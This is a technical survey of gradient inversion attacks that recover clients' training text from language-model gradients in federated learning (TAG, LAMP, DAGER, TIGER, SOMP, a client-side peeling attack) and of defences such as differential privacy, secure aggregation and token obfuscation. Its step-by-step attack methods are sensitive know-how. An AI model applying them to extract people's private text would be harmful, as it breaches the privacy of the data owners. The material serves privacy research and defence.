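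They also trained the network on text with no grammar to learn, made by drawing each word at random according to how common it is. On WikiText the network then got 91.1% of the tokens right, slightly more than after training on real text, so it must have recovered them from the gradient rather than inferred them from context. On CoLA its ROUGE-1 fell from 65.2 to 45.9, so training on similar sentences did help there.

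When the client sent only the sign of each gradient entry, TAG recovered 100% of the WikiText tokens, up from 74.1% with the full gradient. The signs contain less information than the full gradient, and anyone who has the full gradient can compute them, so the full gradient was also sufficient to identify every token. Wu and colleagues checked this result and concluded that comparing signs happened to be a better objective for this task. On CoLA, it was worse. TAG therefore missed a quarter of the WikiText tokens because of how it compared gradients, not because the gradients lacked information.

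For text, Wu and colleagues tested the trained network only with a batch size of one. Because gradients depend on the model's current weights, an attacker may also have to retrain the network as the model changes, and each training run took about three hours.

### How much of the gradient is enough

In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) ran LAMP on selected parts of BERT's gradient. Each of BERT's 12 layers contains 6.47% of the model's 109 million parameters, and a single attention matrix contains 0.54%. On single CoLA sentences, any one layer from the sixth to the ninth gave results comparable to the full gradient. Some single matrices did too, such as the query matrix of the fifth layer and the key matrices of the fourth and eighth.

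Text recovered from the full gradient had a ROUGE-1 of 89.9, compared with 81.8 from the gradient of the first layer's key matrix and 66.9 from that of its value matrix. The gradient of the whole first layer gave only 67.0, although it contains the key matrix's gradient and a perfect search would therefore do at least as well with it. Differences of this size may be partly chance, because Li, Xu and Dras used only ten batches per dataset, which means ten sentences when each batch is a single sentence.

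It makes sense that half a percent can be enough, because every layer processes the same tokens. A second layer's gradient mostly repeats what the first already reveals about the sentence. The total number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much more a gradient reveals than an embedding.

Gradients from larger batches may be less redundant. With two sentences per batch, text recovered from the full gradient had a ROUGE-1 of 71.2 and text recovered from the first query matrix alone had 45.7, compared with 89.9 and 79.9 for single sentences. That would fit the algebra, since more tokens share the same matrix. These figures also come from only ten batches each.

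### Why the same attacks failed on GPT-2

Most of these results are for BERT. *DAGER* later compared TAG and LAMP on BERT and GPT-2, with both models learning the two-class CoLA task. These are the ROUGE-1 scores over 100 batches of each size:

| Model and attack | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TAG | 78.9 | 68.9 | 56.3 | 45.9 |
| BERT, LAMP | 89.6 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
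| GPT-2, TAG | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2, LAMP | 73.3 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 8.9 |

On GPT-2, LAMP took about 68 hours to process the 100 batches of eight. In a separate test with a single text of 512 tokens, its ROUGE-1 was 10.1.

The gap most likely comes from tuning. Balunović and colleagues chose the settings for TAG and LAMP by trying many combinations on BERT, and the later comparison kept the settings from the original studies. TAG's distance also depends on the size of the gradient entries, so settings that suit one model may fail on another. Vocabulary size probably mattered less. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and BERT has 30,522, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding about small vocabularies, but the larger vocabulary adds less than one bit of uncertainty per token.

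TAG can work on GPT-2 under other conditions. Gupta and colleagues ran it on single sentences with next-word prediction as the task, and in their best example it recovered most of the words, roughly in order. Their task gave the attacker more information than a two-class label would, and they showed the best of 20 attempts.

The GPT-2 gradients contained enough information to recover the text, since *DAGER*'s attack recovered the same kind of CoLA batches from them without error. The high resolution that the 2023 claim attributed to gradients therefore did not help an attacker who used the wrong search method. TAG and LAMP treat the gradient as one long list of numbers to match, and do not use the fact that each column of a first-layer gradient is a weighted sum of vectors from a known, finite table.

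## Exact recovery from attention gradients: DAGER

DAGER, short for Discreteness-Based Attack on Gradients for Exact Recovery, exploits the structure that TAG and LAMP ignore. The attacker, again an honest-but-curious server, tests each token in the vocabulary to see whether its vector could be among the inputs behind the leaked gradient. The attack needs no labels, text lengths, language model or embedding-table gradient. On GPT-2, it needs only the gradients of two query matrices, which make up less than 1% of the model's 137 million gradient entries.

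### When every input lies in the gradient's span

The gradient of a query matrix is ∇W = XᵀE, where the rows of X are the layer's inputs and E is the error matrix, with one row per token. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker needs the converse, that every input is a weighted sum of the columns. *DAGER* proves this when the total number of tokens T is smaller than the model's width d and E has full rank T, meaning that no token's error row is a weighted sum of the others.

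The second condition does most of the work. If the error rows are independent, there is a matrix R for which ER is the identity matrix, and then

∇W R = XᵀER = Xᵀ

so each input is a combination of the gradient's columns, with the weights given by R. The attacker doesn't know R, but it's enough that it exists. The inputs themselves may repeat. The first condition keeps the columns from filling the whole space.

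The errors are usually independent if the loss depends on every token, as it does in sentence classification. The exception in next-word training is the last token of each text, which is only a prediction target and so never enters the gradient as an input. *DAGER* still reports scores above 99 for this task with 16 film reviews per batch. Kalikman and colleagues leave the last token out when they score attacks.

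### The span check in three dimensions

If a layer of width 3 receives two tokens with the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their errors are (1, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 3), the gradient has the columns (1, 2, 3), (2, −1, 1) and (1, 3, 4). None of these columns is an input, but they all lie in the plane z = x + y, and so do both inputs.

The attacker can now test any candidate (x, y, z) by its distance from this plane, which is |x + y − z| / √3. For (1, 0, 0) the distance is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the attacker rejects it. For (1, 1, 2) the distance is zero because the vector is the sum of the two real inputs, so the candidate passes even though neither token has this vector.

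In a real model the attacker finds the subspace with a singular value decomposition, a standard method for extracting the independent directions of a matrix. The distance of a candidate vector v is the length of whatever remains after subtracting its projection onto that subspace:

distance(v) = ‖v − proj(v)‖

Because computers round numbers, the distance for a true input is rarely exactly zero. *DAGER* accepts distances below 0.00001 at the first layer and below 0.001 at the second. Rounding also makes the independent directions harder to count, so the attacker discards those with tiny singular values. With exact numbers, this count would give the number of independent inputs in the batch, and *SPEAR* uses it to find the number of images in a batch. A count that is somewhat too high may do little harm. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas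 (2026) used similar subspaces to guide an optimisation and found that moderately overestimating the batch size generally preserved or improved the reconstruction.

### How often a wrong token passes

A false positive in three dimensions has to satisfy only one equation, but in GPT-2, a batch of 32 independent tokens leaves 736 of the 768 dimensions outside the subspace, so a wrong candidate would have to satisfy 736 equations. A random vector of length 1 is typically about 0.98 away from such a subspace. Even with 391 tokens, the typical distance is 0.70, which is 70,000 times the first-layer threshold. In exact arithmetic, a random vector has zero probability of lying in the subspace whenever T is smaller than d.

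Token vectors aren't random, however. In a test on GPT-2 with 32 texts and 391 tokens in total, the first-layer check reduced the roughly 50,000 possible starting tokens to just under 300, when only 32 were right. A likely reason is that GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector. Suppose that "the" occurs at positions 1 and 6 somewhere in the batch and that "Maria" occurs at position 1. Then, apart from a normalisation step,

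"Maria" at 6 = "Maria" at 1 + "the" at 6 − "the" at 1

All three vectors on the right are real inputs, so "Maria" at position 6 nearly passes even though no text has it there. This accident, like (1, 1, 2), would let through tokens that occur elsewhere in the batch. A further check at the second layer, where the vectors no longer have this simple additive form, left exactly the 32 true starting tokens.

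### From tokens to sentences

Before the first attention step, each vector depends only on a token and its position. The attacker can therefore compute the vector for every pair of token and position and run the check on each one. This leaves a set of possible tokens for each position, and the last position where any token passes gives the length of the longest text.

A batch might consist of the sentence about Maria Keller and "The court postponed the hearing in Geneva until next Friday". If there are no false positives, the set for position 1 is "Maria" and "The", and the set for position 2 is "Keller" and "court". The attacker still has to find out which words belong to the same text.

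To do so, the attacker runs possible openings through the model's first layer and checks the resulting hidden states against the gradient of the second layer's query matrix. "Maria Keller" passes because its hidden state also arose on the client's machine, while "Maria court" fails because its hidden state did not. The attacker then extends the two surviving openings with "starts" and "postponed", checks the four results, and continues until no extension passes, finally keeping the B distinct sequences that fit best.

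This works because GPT-2 has causal attention, in which a hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it. The attacker can therefore check the start of a sentence without knowing the rest, and never has to undo a correct choice. This is called a greedy search. The two ten-word sentences take at most 40 second-layer checks, while the sets of words allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sentences.

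LLaMA models make the attacker's job slightly harder. They use rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys inside the attention step instead of adding position vectors at the input. The first-layer check therefore returns a single unordered set of tokens for the whole batch, and the second-layer check has to try more tokens at each position. The running time grows with the fourth power of the text length instead of the third, and with the cube of the batch size in both cases.

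### The limit set by the model's width

The main tests used three collections of short texts with two classes each. CoLA sentences typically have 4 to 9 words, texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) have 4 to 13, and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews have 10 to 27. These are the average ROUGE-1 scores from *DAGER* over 100 batches of each size:

| Model and texts | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 |
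|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (width 768), CoLA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (width 4,096), CoLA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

On GPT-2, DAGER fails when the total number of tokens reaches the model's embedding dimension of 768. At typical lengths, 64 CoLA sentences have fewer than 600 words, while 64 film reviews have between 640 and about 1,700 words, and usually more tokens than words. The number of texts matters only because it affects the number of tokens. A single document from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to 512 tokens, is within this limit, and DAGER recovered such documents perfectly, while LAMP had a ROUGE-1 of 10.1.

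Wider models leak more because the same tokens fill a smaller part of the space. A batch of 1,000 independent tokens is too large for GPT-2, but in LLaMA-2 7B it leaves more than 3,000 dimensions for ruling out wrong candidates. Two sizes of GPT-2 give a closer comparison. On batches of 64 film reviews, DAGER's reconstructions had a ROUGE-1 of 44.1 for the larger model, which has a width of 1,280, and 2.8 for the smaller one.

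Other differences between models mattered less. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for two epochs (two passes through the training data) hardly changed the scores. A larger vocabulary means more candidates to check, but DAGER still scored above 99 on LLaMA-3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, for batches of 32 film reviews.

The decline near the limit is gradual partly because the attack can still recover some text when the gradient has full rank. In that case, the attacker discards the weakest directions and keeps at most d − 20, so that at least some candidates can fail. This raised the ROUGE-1 score for 128 CoLA sentences from zero to 30.3.

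For GPT-2, the attack took less than 8 minutes per batch on one graphics processor at every batch size. For LLaMA-2 7B, it took about five hours for a batch of 128 film reviews, which is slow but feasible for a server operator who wants one client's data.

The attack is less general than its scores for 128 short reviews suggest, because eight documents of 512 tokens would already fill LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) reran DAGER on longer texts in *FedSpy-LLM*. On clinical notes, with GPT-2 learning to predict the next word, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score fell from 71.2 for batches of 16 to 1.9 for batches of 64.

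Meerza and colleagues also found lower scores than the original study on the same datasets. For film reviews at a batch size of 32, DAGER scored 75.3, against 98.0 in the original. They attribute the drop to the larger number of tokens and to repeated tokens, which interfere with the search. Their exact figures call for some caution, because for 16 CoLA sentences they report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores of 100 but a ROUGE-L of only 63.7. A text with every word pair right should also have nearly all its words in the right order.

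DAGER also makes errors when texts begin alike. In examples from *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026), it returned the opening "I saw this movie when in another movie" twice and lost the sentence that followed it. DAGER has to separate such texts using the second layer's gradient and in its final choice among similar sequences, and this becomes harder as the gradient approaches full rank.

Width doesn't explain every imperfect result. On Gemma-3-4B, a newer model from Google, Kalikman and colleagues measured a ROUGE-1 of 93.7 for single texts of 16 tokens and 85.8 for batches of eight, although the 128 tokens in such a batch are far below the model's width. They had to raise the second-layer threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 because stricter values rejected true candidates. A threshold tuned on one model evidently doesn't suit every other model, and small amounts of added noise can defeat the check.

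### Why encoders are harder

In an encoder such as BERT, every token attends to every other. The second-layer hidden state of "Maria" depends on "Monday" later in the sentence, so the attacker can't check an opening before choosing the rest. The first-layer check still works, but the attacker has to try whole sentences. With eight texts of 20 tokens and eight possible tokens at each position, there are 8²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A greedy search on a causal model would need 64 checks per position, or 1,280 in total.

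DAGER narrows the search for encoders in several ways. It keeps only the B best tokens for each position, and it uses the positions of end-of-text markers to find the lengths of the texts. It starts with the shortest text and removes that text's tokens from the sets once it has found the text. If more than 10 million combinations remain, it tries a random sample of 10 million. The ROUGE-1 scores on BERT were:

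| Texts | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 67.8 |
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 74.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 98.1 | 66.8 | 37.1 |

The cap of 10 million explains much of this pattern. With one text, there is only one candidate per position, so no search is needed. With two candidates per position, the search can be complete for up to 23 positions, which is long enough for most of the film reviews. With four candidates, it can be complete for only up to 11 positions, and with eight, for only up to seven.

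BERT has the same width as the small GPT-2, and eight film reviews contain far fewer tokens than that width. From batches of eight reviews, DAGER recovered the text perfectly on GPT-2, but its ROUGE-1 on BERT was 37.1, close to LAMP's 27.3. The search took almost two hours per batch on BERT, compared with about two minutes on GPT-2. The gradient-matching attacks TAG and LAMP, by contrast, did far better on BERT than on GPT-2. The BERT gradients very probably still determined the text, since the algebra doesn't depend on causal attention, but the attacker had no way to check part of an answer.

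Rotary position encoding makes the problem worse. Kalikman and colleagues considered DAGER for EmbeddingGemma, the encoder described at the start, but didn't run it. This model has no position vectors at the input, so the first-layer check would reveal which tokens a batch contains but not their positions. Two texts of 16 tokens each would leave about 1.3 × 10³⁵ arrangements to try.

### Several training steps at once

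Under FedAvg, the server sees only the accumulated change in the weights, which is the sum of all the gradients multiplied by the learning rate η. For the first layer this sum still has the right form, provided that the embedding table stays fixed:

W_before − W_after = η(XᵀE₁ + XᵀE₂ + …) = Xᵀ · η(E₁ + E₂ + …)

The errors change from step to step, but the inputs do not, so the span check works as before. If each step uses only some of the texts, the errors for the others are zero in that step. The attacker doesn't need to know which texts the client used in each step, as long as each text was used at least once.

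The second layer's inputs do change, because they depend on first-layer weights that the client is training. The method treats them as constant, which is reasonable if the learning rate is small. *DAGER* tested this on GPT-2 with 16 film reviews per client. After ten epochs in batches of four (40 steps) at a learning rate of 0.0001, the ROUGE-1 score was 95.4. Halving the learning rate raised it to 99.8, and a rate of 0.0005 lowered it to 84.2. The number of steps mattered less, with a score of 96.0 after 20 epochs. A client could raise the learning rate further to disrupt the attack, but rates of 0.001 and above are typically too high for the model to learn well.

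### Training only a small part of the model

Many organisations adapt large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it. The layer then uses W₀ + AC, where A has d rows and r columns and C has r rows and d columns. The rank r is usually far smaller than d. The client sends gradients only for the thin matrices, and for A this gradient is

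∇A = XᵀECᵀ

Its columns are still weighted sums of the layer's inputs, so the span check applies. But there are only r columns, which span at most r dimensions, so the total number of tokens must stay below r instead of d. A wider model no longer helps the attacker.

With r = 256, DAGER had a ROUGE-1 of 94.8 on batches of four film reviews with LLaMA-3.1 8B. The experimenters first trained the model for three epochs because C normally starts as all zeros, which makes ∇A zero at the first step. For a few steps after that, the rank of ∇A can still be too low for the attack.

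Whether this result reflects normal practice depends on the rank. *DAGER* calls 256 standard for LLaMA-2, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, give a typical range of 1 to 64. Even at rank 64, six sentences of ten or eleven tokens would use up the available dimensions. Sami and colleagues found that DAGER's recovery of 16-token texts deteriorated sharply once the rank fell below 16. Meerza and colleagues tested DAGER with SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning. DAGER's ROUGE-1 on batches of four CoLA sentences fell from 100 to 58.2 on GPT-2 and to 48.7 on LLaMA-2 7B.

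A low rank offers much less protection if the server is malicious. Sami and colleagues altered the pretrained model before sending it to clients, so that each column of a LoRA gradient consisted mostly of the vector for one chosen position. At rank 4, one layer revealed four tokens, and four layers together revealed nearly all of a 16-token text. They did not try to keep the altered model accurate, so a client who checked its performance might notice the change, though possibly only after sending the gradient.

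## Noisy and averaged gradients: TIGER, SOMP and the defences

DAGER needs clean gradients from a limited number of tokens. Clients may round their gradients, add noise, or send them through a system that averages many clients' updates before anyone sees them. Attacks published in 2026 recover some text under each of these conditions, but they usually recover less than DAGER and require more assumptions.

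### What noise does to the span check

Suppose a client adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of a query matrix's gradient. The gradient then has full rank, because the noise points in all directions. The directions that come from the text still stand out if their singular values are well above those of the noise, but they are slightly tilted. In a model of width d, the tilt moves a true input of length 1 away from a direction with singular value s by roughly

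σ√d / s

With d = 768, s = 1 and σ = 0.00001, this is about 0.0003. A wrong token is typically at a distance of 0.7 or more, so right and wrong tokens are still easy to tell apart. But DAGER rejects both because its first-layer threshold is 0.00001.

Rounding has a similar effect. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps only two or three significant digits. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients of Gemma-3-4B in this format, DAGER's ROUGE-1 fell to zero, although the client had done nothing to protect its data.

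### TIGER minimises the distance

Their own attack, TIGER, has no threshold. The attacker starts with random vectors in place of the token embeddings, runs them through the first 15 layers of the model, and measures how far each hidden state v lies from the subspace of that layer's leaked query gradient. The loss adds up these distances over all layers and positions:

ℓ_forward = Σ distance(v / ‖v‖)²

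Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to reduce this loss, and the attacker replaces each one with the nearest token embedding only after the descent finishes. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 prevents a trivial solution in which the vectors shrink towards zero. The search uses input gradients, as gradient matching does, but each step takes less computation because the target is a fixed set of subspaces. The attacker doesn't have to compute a parameter gradient for every guess and then differentiate through it.

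In a causal model, TIGER recovers one token at a time, with 500 random starting vectors per token and 3,000 steps for each. The first tokens of different texts all have the same low loss, so the search could find the same one repeatedly. A penalty steers it away from the directions of first tokens it has already found. Without this penalty, ROUGE-1 on noisy batches of four fell from 54.9 to 32.0.

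In an encoder every hidden state depends on the whole text, so TIGER has to adjust all the vectors together, which makes repetition a bigger problem. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) span the plane z = x + y. A guess that contains (1, 0, 1) twice has a forward loss of zero but spans only a line in that plane. TIGER therefore adds a backward loss, which measures how far the directions of the leaked subspace lie from the span of the guessed hidden states. The repeated guess has a high backward loss because its span misses the plane's second direction.

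When Kalikman and colleagues removed the backward loss in a test with four texts of 32 tokens each, ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4. None of the ten attacks returned four different texts, and in three of them all four reconstructions converged on the same text.

### How much text survives the noise

The tests used passages from Wikipedia (the WikiText collection), with ten batches per setting. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for texts of 16 tokens on Gemma-3-4B, as it learned to predict the next token:

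| Attack and batch size | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, B = 1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TIGER, B = 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| TIGER, B = 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| TIGER, B = 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

For a single text, noise that completely defeats DAGER barely affects TIGER. Noise and a larger batch together reduce recovery much more than either does alone. The length of the texts matters less than their number. At σ = 0.00005, ROUGE-1 was 91.2 for a single text of 128 tokens and 39.7 for eight texts of 16 tokens, the same total length. Later tokens are easier to find once the attacker has the beginning of a text right.

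Part of TIGER's advantage comes from assuming that the attacker knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is, and therefore how many directions of the gradient to keep. DAGER has to infer that number from the singular values, which is difficult once noise has given the matrix full rank. DAGER also kept its original first-layer threshold in these tests. Its scores of zero show how fragile that check is, and a looser threshold might have recovered some text.

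The second model was the text encoder EmbeddingGemma. Here the gradients came from training it to classify texts, with random labels:

| Batch size | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, σ = 0.00001 | LAMP, no noise | LAMP, σ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 48.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 80.9 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 60.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 22.9 |

Without noise, TIGER recovers most of the words even from 16 texts at once, which DAGER could not attempt on this model. The smallest amount of noise tested removes nearly all of that advantage for batches of four or more. A ROUGE-1 of about 20 means little here, because LAMP reaches it on large batches with or without noise, probably by guessing common words. These results don't show that encoders are inherently better protected, because the tests fixed σ rather than the ratio of noise to gradient, and the same σ disturbs a model with smaller gradients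 more.

TIGER recovers word order poorly, even from clean encoder gradients. For one text of 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 64.5 but ROUGE-L was only 26.5. Unlike LAMP, TIGER doesn't use a language model to arrange the words, and Kalikman and colleagues suggest adding one.

Rounding gradients to bfloat16 weakened TIGER much less than noise did. On batches of four, its ROUGE-1 fell from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma-3-4B and from 72.2 to 65.5 on EmbeddingGemma.

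### SOMP separates mixed texts

Like DAGER, TIGER needs the number of tokens to stay below the model's width. SOMP (Subspace-Guided Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which Li and Li published in March 2026, gets around part of this problem by using a different property. The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its texts:

g_mix = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

If the attacker had a list of candidate texts that included the right ones, they could compute the gradient of each candidate and look for the few that add up to the leaked gradient. In signal processing, this is called sparse recovery, because only B of the many candidates should have a non-zero weight.

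SOMP builds its list of candidate sentences in two steps. It first ranks tokens by how well they fit the first layer's query gradient, which it splits by attention head. A token that fits well in many heads is more plausible than one that fits in a single head by chance. A beam search then assembles the best tokens into sentences, using the second layer's gradient and the model's next-word probabilities. These steps don't have to be exact, because a wrong candidate does no harm as long as SOMP's last stage rejects it.

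The last stage picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to g_mix, estimates its weight, and subtracts its contribution. It then picks the candidate that best matches the remainder, re-estimates all the weights, and repeats this until it has B texts or almost nothing is left. The attacker doesn't know the labels and uses the same stand-in label for every candidate. In Li and Li's ablations, removing this stage lowered the scores more than any other change.

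The scores for batches of 16 on GPT-J-6B, a model with a width of 4,096, were:

| Texts | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 31.6 | 76.4 |
| CoLA sentences | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| SST-2 sentences | 87.1 | 92.6 |

The gain is large only for the long reviews. Sixteen of them can contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice the model's width, so DAGER's check may be of little use. Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, but elsewhere in their paper they label the same IMDB and CoLA figures for batches of four and eight ROUGE-2. The comparison between the attacks holds under either label, but comparisons with scores from other studies are less reliable.

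SOMP's reconstructions are readable but not always faithful. In one example, a reviewer's remark that they could not stay "indifferent" to a director's films is reconstructed with "different" instead. This may be because SOMP groups similar candidates before the last stage and keeps only one from each group, which may not be the correct one. Grouping only identical candidates raised the score for batches of eight reviews from 73.5 to 81.4.

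Noise makes SOMP recover much less text. On GPT-2, with one film review per gradient, its ROUGE-1 fell from 78.1 at σ = 0.00001 to 26.7 at 0.0001 and 9.6 at 0.0005. A token that drops out of the first ranking can't return later, and a larger pool of tokens slows the search.

### One client against the others

SOMP's attacker is a server that sees a single client's gradient. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* gives the attack to an ordinary participant. Every client receives the model before and after each round, and can work out the average gradient G of all c clients from the difference. Subtracting the attacker's own gradient G_own leaves the average of the others:

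R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1)

The attacker collects the words from the gradient of the embedding table and builds candidate sentences from them. The gradient of the output table, which the model uses to score possible next tokens, helps the attacker put the words in order. Its row for "chemotherapy" contains the hidden states of the openings that came before this word, so the attacker can compare "Maria Keller starts" with it. The attack recovered nothing when the experimenters removed this signal, but it still recovered about half as many sentences as the full attack when they removed the language model's fluency score. In LAMP, most of the information about word order came from the language model.

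The attacker then checks each candidate sentence. If a sentence was in the training data, the contributions of all its tokens should appear in R with the same scaling factor. The attacker accepts a sentence only if the factors match for at least three tokens, including one near the end. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of accepted sentences from R and searches the remainder again, a process the paper calls peeling.

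In the main test, other clients trained Pythia-160M on 128 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The sentences totalled about 2,000 tokens, well above the model's width of 768. The attack recovered 100 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 through peeling, and accepted no wrong ones. It also recovered names and complete phone numbers from a batch of company emails.

DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in any of the tests. Exact match exaggerates the new attack's advantage, at least over DAGER, which can't find the last token of a text in next-word training and so fails even when it recovers every other token. The new attack can find the last token because that token leaves a trace in the output table.

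The attack can exceed the limit set by the model's width because Pythia and GPT-J run the attention and feed-forward steps of a layer side by side on the same input. In the first layer, the feed-forward result for each token therefore depends only on that token, so the attacker can compute it for every token in the vocabulary. The number of distinct tokens is then limited by the inner width of the feed-forward step, which is larger than the model's width. On GPT-2, which runs the two steps one after the other, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, but only 38 were right.

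It also requires the clients to train all the weights without dropout (the random switching-off of some numbers during training) and the server to take a plain average of the updates. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average, exact recovery fell to zero. This protection may not last, because the rescaling in the first round keeps little more than the signs of the entries, and Wu and colleagues' experiments with single texts showed that signs alone can be enough to recover text.

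### Differential privacy

A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if adding or removing one text changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each text's gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a bound C, and then adds noise proportional to C.

Clipping alone does little against these attacks. It multiplies all the error rows of a text by the same factor, so the columns of the gradient still span the same subspace. The client attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences, the same as without clipping. Clipping is meant to limit how far any one text can stand out above the noise.

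The TIGER and SOMP tests added noise without clipping gradients or calculating ε, so neither attack has broken a differential-privacy guarantee. The noise was also far smaller than such a guarantee normally requires. If the clipping bound C is 1, the noise on the sum of the gradients has a standard deviation of 1, and the client averages 16 texts, then the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06. That is 60 times the strongest noise that Kalikman and colleagues tested. In a 768 × 768 matrix, this noise alone produces singular values of up to about 3.5, while the norm of the average clipped gradient can't exceed 1, so the noise hides the subspace that all these attacks depend on.

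A larger batch reduces the noise per entry, but reduces each text's share of the gradient by the same factor. This makes the method usable, because the trend common to many texts survives the averaging while a single text remains hidden. With small batches, the method greatly reduces accuracy. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with noisy gradients, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01, and approached chance at σ = 1.

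Their own attack tests stopped at a noise level of 0.001. Clients could apparently have added ten times as much noise with little loss of accuracy, and nobody knows how much text TIGER would recover at that level. In the client attack, every amount of noise tested reduced exact recovery to zero. Even informal noise is a better defence than the results of DAGER's successors might suggest, especially for batches of several texts, though it doesn't guarantee protection against future attacks.

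Noise that the server adds after collecting the updates protects clients from each other and from later users of the model, but not from the server.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In the simplest version, two clients agree on a list of random numbers. One client adds them to its update and the other subtracts them. Each update then looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

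Kalikman and colleagues did not test TIGER against this defence. The closest test is the client attack, where the attacker also sees only a combined update. That attack can recover whole sentences from the sum, so the cryptography alone does not protect the text. The protection comes from the number of tokens combined in the sum. On Pythia-160M, the attack recovered a little over 40% of 512 sentences of up to 8 tokens, but only 8% (42 sentences) when the sentences had up to 16 tokens. The rate approaches zero for still larger sums.

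A round with thousands of phones is therefore much safer than one with four hospitals that each contribute a small batch. Secure aggregation also combines well with differential privacy, because each client can add a small part of the noise and the server receives only the sum, which contains the full amount.

### Replacing the tokens before training

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* proposes GHOST, which changes the text instead of the gradient. For each token, GHOST looks for others with a nearby vector but a different meaning. It excludes candidates that share a dictionary form with the original (as "went" and "go" do), have the original among their own nearest neighbours, or share too many neighbours with it. From the rest, it chooses the combination that keeps the model's hidden states as close as possible to those of the real text. The client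 then trains on the result, so even a perfect gradient attack would recover only the altered text.

The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens when GHOST was used. GHOST also remained effective against attackers who knew the method and its settings. The best classifiers trained with it reached an F1 score of 0.92, and the best text generators reached a perplexity of 5.45, both comparable to training on the original text.

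The evidence is weaker than that for differential privacy because it consists of failed attacks. The paper's privacy theorem gives an upper limit on how much the gradients of the original and altered text differ, but a proof of protection would need a lower limit. The substitutes help training because they produce hidden states similar to the original's, but an attacker who has recovered the altered text might use that similarity to search for the original. The tests against informed attackers make this less worrying, but they can't rule out a better attack.

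### Do clients ever send such gradients?

A more basic objection is that real fine-tuning seldom exposes the gradients these attacks need. Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that the code of earlier attacks computed the victim's gradient with the model in evaluation mode. This mode switches off dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers inside the model, often 10%, to zero during training. In real training, the client doesn't send the pattern of zeros, so the attacker can't reproduce the gradient exactly even with the right text.

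On a single CoLA sentence, dropout at a rate of 0.1 lowered LAMP's ROUGE-1 on BERT from 90 to 80, and a rate of 0.3 lowered it to 50. On a longer SST-2 sentence, a rate of 0.1 lowered it from 73.7 to 33.3. These are individual examples, but the mistake in the code means that the published scores of older attacks are too high for clients who train with dropout.

Dropout would also interfere with the exact attacks. If it sets a tenth of a token vector's entries to zero before the first layer, the original vector is about √0.1, or 0.32, away from the one used to compute the gradient. That is far above DAGER's threshold, though still well below the typical distance of a wrong token. A method that tolerates larger distances might still work, and some attacks already estimate the dropout pattern along with the text, according to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token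 Obfuscation*. Dropout is also an obstacle for fewer models now, since the standard settings of LLaMA and Gemma don't use it.

Wang and Li also point out that clients normally send the change in their weights after several training steps. In their tests, LAMP reconstructed "julie felt hot" from a gradient but recovered none of its three words from a weight change, even after one step on one sentence. With plain gradient descent, a one-step weight change is as informative as the gradient, so the failure probably comes from LAMP's search. Later attacks do much better. Li and Li measured a ROUGE-1 of 95.7 for SOMP on GPT-2 even after a client had made 20 passes through its film reviews, and DAGER had a similar score. Both results are for small learning rates and clients with few texts. A client that trains on thousands of documents between uploads would exceed the token limits of either attack.

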